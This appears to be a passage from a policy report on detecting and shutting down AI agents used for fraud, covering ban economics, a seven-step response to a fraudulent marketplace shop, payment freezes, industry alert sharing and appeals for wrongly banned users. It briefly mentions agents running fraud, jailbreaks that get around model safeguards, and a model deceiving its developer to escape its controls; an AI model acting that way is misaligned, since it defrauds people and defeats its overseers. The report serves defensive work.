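He loses money only if the platform closes the account before day c/v. With c = $13 and v = $2, that is 6.5 days. He loses $7 if the ban comes on day three and makes $7 if it comes on day ten. A late ban still protects the next victim, but it gives him no financial reason to stop buying accounts.

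These inputs and the daily earnings in the table are illustrative. The $0.26 and $350 are the prices given earlier for US phone verification and an Uber driver account.

| Account | Cost | Earnings a day | A ban must come within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $13 | $2 | 6.5 days |
| Phone-verified account | $0.26 | $2 | About 3 hours |
| Rented headphone shop | $50 | $120 | 10 hours |
| Driver account | $350 | $20 | 17.5 days |

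The headphone shop brings in $3,600 over 30 days, so it recovers its rent before the first buyer notices that her parcel is late. A marketplace that waits for complaints would therefore ban the shop too late to stop it from recovering that money.

The marketplace could, however, delay the operator's earnings. If it holds each payment for h days and keeps any money it still holds when it closes the account, the deadline moves to h + c/v. With a seven-day hold, the marketplace would have about 7.4 days to catch the headphone shop, and it could return the held money to buyers. Honest sellers would also wait a week for their money, unless the marketplace used the hold only for new or suspicious shops.

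If an operator has many accounts, what matters is the average profit per account. Suppose a platform closes half of his $13 accounts after one day and the rest after 20. He loses $11 on each account in the first group but makes $27 on each in the second, for an average profit of $8. The platform could truthfully announce that it catches half of all bad accounts within a day while the operator still makes money.

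Closing linked accounts together helps mainly because it leaves the operator with no working accounts while he replaces them. If he has 20 accounts and loses one a day, he can replace each one while the other 19 keep earning. If he loses all 20 at once and needs three days to replace them, he also loses $120 in earnings. But he may have spare accounts ready, as the proxy networks that resold Claude apparently did when Anthropic banned their accounts.

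The calculation doesn't apply to agents that aren't trying to make money. The moderator of the German wiki could delete posts indefinitely without making the swarm unprofitable, and the posts stopped only after OpenAI apparently noticed them.

### Closing the headphone shop

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists detailed plans for responding to AI incidents as work still to be done. Perez found no law that specifies the order in which to stop the parts of an agent. One possible sequence for the marketplace starts when several buyers report false tracking numbers.

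1. **Preserve the logs.** The marketplace copies the shop's messages, logins, device records and payout changes to a place the shop's users can't edit. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, also recommends keeping a timeline of the response and a record of each decision. The marketplace contacts the police early, because model providers may delete their records. As Anthropic explains, a US government agency can ask it to preserve data for 90 days before anyone obtains an order to disclose it.
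2. **Limit the account.** Staff hold the shop's payouts at once and pause new orders. They leave the account open so that buyers can still send messages and request refunds.
3. **Trace linked accounts.** Six other shops pay into the same bank account. Five of them changed their stock and began using the same new device in the same week. The sixth has sold second-hand books from one address for years.
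4. **Act on them together.** The marketplace limits the five suspicious shops within the same few minutes. It asks the bookseller about the shared bank account before doing anything to her shop.
5. **Notify others.** It tells the mule's bank and other marketplaces which payout account and device the shops used. It doesn't know which model the agent ran on, but it can send likely providers the wording and times of several messages. A provider that finds them in its logs can identify the reseller's key and ask the reseller to cut off its customer.
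6. **Contact the account holder.** Staff use the phone number and email address from before the shop changed hands, because the operator may control the current ones. They ask the woman for her chat messages and the record of the $50 payment.
7. **Restore the innocent.** If one of the five holders turns out to be a victim of theft, the marketplace ends every open session and returns the account with a new password. It also tells everyone who received the alert that she was not responsible.

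Limiting the first shop may warn the operator before the marketplace has found the other shops. Waiting would give the marketplace more time to trace them, but more buyers could lose money. Holding payouts during a short search is a reasonable compromise because it looks like a routine check and preserves money for refunds. If the agent is doing something a refund can't fix, such as threatening people, the marketplace should stop it immediately and accept that it may not find the other accounts.

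### Freezing stolen money

Brazil recently changed how banks handle the same choice. Customers who lose money through Pix, the country's instant payment system, can ask their bank to start a recovery. Banco Central do Brasil (2025) describes an improvement that lets banks trace, block and return money from accounts further down the chain as well as the first. In the central bank's example, a shared system starts from the victim's payment and follows the money through mule accounts at several institutions. An algorithm then selects which paths to block first, and the system notifies the banks involved.

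Banks used to analyse a case before blocking the money. Because criminals spread the money so quickly, under the new rule banks can block a suspicious account immediately and investigate afterwards (Correio Braziliense, 2026). The headphone sequence also limits the shop before anyone has proved fraud. But Brazil's central bank has an advantage over the marketplace because it runs a system that many banks must use, and no comparable system connects marketplaces, hosting companies and model providers.

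In the United States, the FBI tells victims to contact their bank as soon as they recognise a fraud. In 2025 it used its domestic freezing procedure in 3,574 incidents and froze $507 million of the $833 million in losses, or about 61%. Security Point Break (2026) gives the FBI's overall totals as 3,900 incidents, $1.16 billion in attempted theft and $679 million frozen, or 58%. Subtracting the domestic cases leaves about 326, presumably international, in which the FBI froze around 53% of the money.

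In the Lloyds data described earlier, less than 15% of the money was still in the mules' accounts after a day. The FBI's success rate may be higher because its cases involve slower transfers or quicker reports, and because banks can sometimes freeze money after it has moved on. Neither source compares similar cases reported at different speeds, so we can't tell how much quick reporting alone improves recovery.

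Speed probably matters for agents too, but for a different reason. The stolen money can be in only a limited number of places, and the recruiter can't spend it once a bank has frozen it. But if a provider freezes an agent's account, the operator still has the program and can restart it elsewhere.

### Who can warn the other companies?

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in frontier AI models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants.

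Members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation. Distillation is a fairly similar problem, because the customers doing it can also hide behind resellers and large numbers of accounts. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how companies were putting the agreement into practice, and the forum's updates don't report the number of alerts or how quickly members acted on them.

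An alert about headphones would probably fall outside the agreement. The agreement defines "threats" as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or manipulate them, whereas the headphone operator pays for access and uses the model normally. Marketplaces, banks and resellers also aren't listed as participants. The forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

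Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the EU mostly concern serious dangers, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, so they would rarely cover a fraudulent shop. According to Perez, California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, and EU deadlines range from two to 15 days. Even if these laws covered the shop, a report on day 15 would arrive after the $13 account in the example had earned $30. California and New York require disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither law gives the authority that receives the report the power to stop the agent.

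Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. For economic harms such as fraud, someone often had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For agents, people more often lacked the technical ability to intervene. The database probably overstates how often nobody intervenes, since an agent stopped early is less likely to make the news.

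*Risks and Controls* identifies a similar gap between companies, which have no established forum for halting agents together. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted a shared service. Perez gives the example of the Conficker computer worm, which antivirus companies and internet registries worked together to contain from 2008. One participant called the group a coalition of the willing that couldn't force its members to do anything. A voluntary group can work when every member wants to stop the threat, but it is less reliable when one of them earns fees from the suspicious customer.

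Any shared channel would also have to check who is sending an alert. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could report a competitor's shop and get five platforms to close it.

### When the closed account belongs to someone innocent

UK financial firms ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25, up from 45,091 in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The figure covers cases where financial crime was the main reason, including crimes such as benefits fraud, so it is much broader than money muling. The data don't show how many of these customers were innocent. The tenfold rise could reflect more crime, better detection or greater caution among banks.

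AI companies' figures are a little more informative. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The 42,000 overturned bans were about 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but that isn't an error rate, because 96.5% of bans were never appealed. People probably opened many of those accounts in bulk, but some may have belonged to innocent customers who gave up or never saw the notice.

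A company could estimate its real error rate by reviewing a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose holders never appealed. If careful reviewers found 20 mistakes in 1,000 closures, the rate would be about 2%. At that rate, 11.4 million bans would include about 228,000 wrongly closed accounts.

The fairest way to limit the damage is to restrict only what the suspected agent is using. A marketplace can hold recent payouts without freezing money a seller earned before anything changed, and a model provider can block one key while leaving the customer's other work running. Anthropic lets many banned users log in to export their data, which reduces the harm if the ban was a mistake. A restriction should also expire after a few days unless someone finds new reasons to extend it. Perez proposes a similar rule for government orders to stop AI agents, and would also require stated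 reasons, conditions for resuming and prompt review.

The account holder needs to know enough to answer the accusation. If the platform tells her that her payout account, device and stock all changed on Tuesday, she can explain that she has moved house and hired an assistant. She couldn't do that if it mentioned only "suspicious activity". The platform can give her these facts without revealing the thresholds that set off the alert. More detail would also help an operator avoid the next check, so the platform could keep the rest of the evidence for an independent reviewer.

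Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear an account holder's appeal, and should hear it soon if her income depends on the account. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would give companies 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a stop order and require an answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. A platform could follow a similar timetable for an account holder's appeal and cover her losses if it misses the deadline.

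A theft victim must also be able to appeal without logging in to the stolen account. Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach its appeal form, which could shut out a victim who has lost access. A platform could let her prove her identity through contact details she gave before the theft. Someone who lent out an account could also claim it was stolen, so the reviewer should check when the password changed, where earlier logins came from and whether the owner received any rent.
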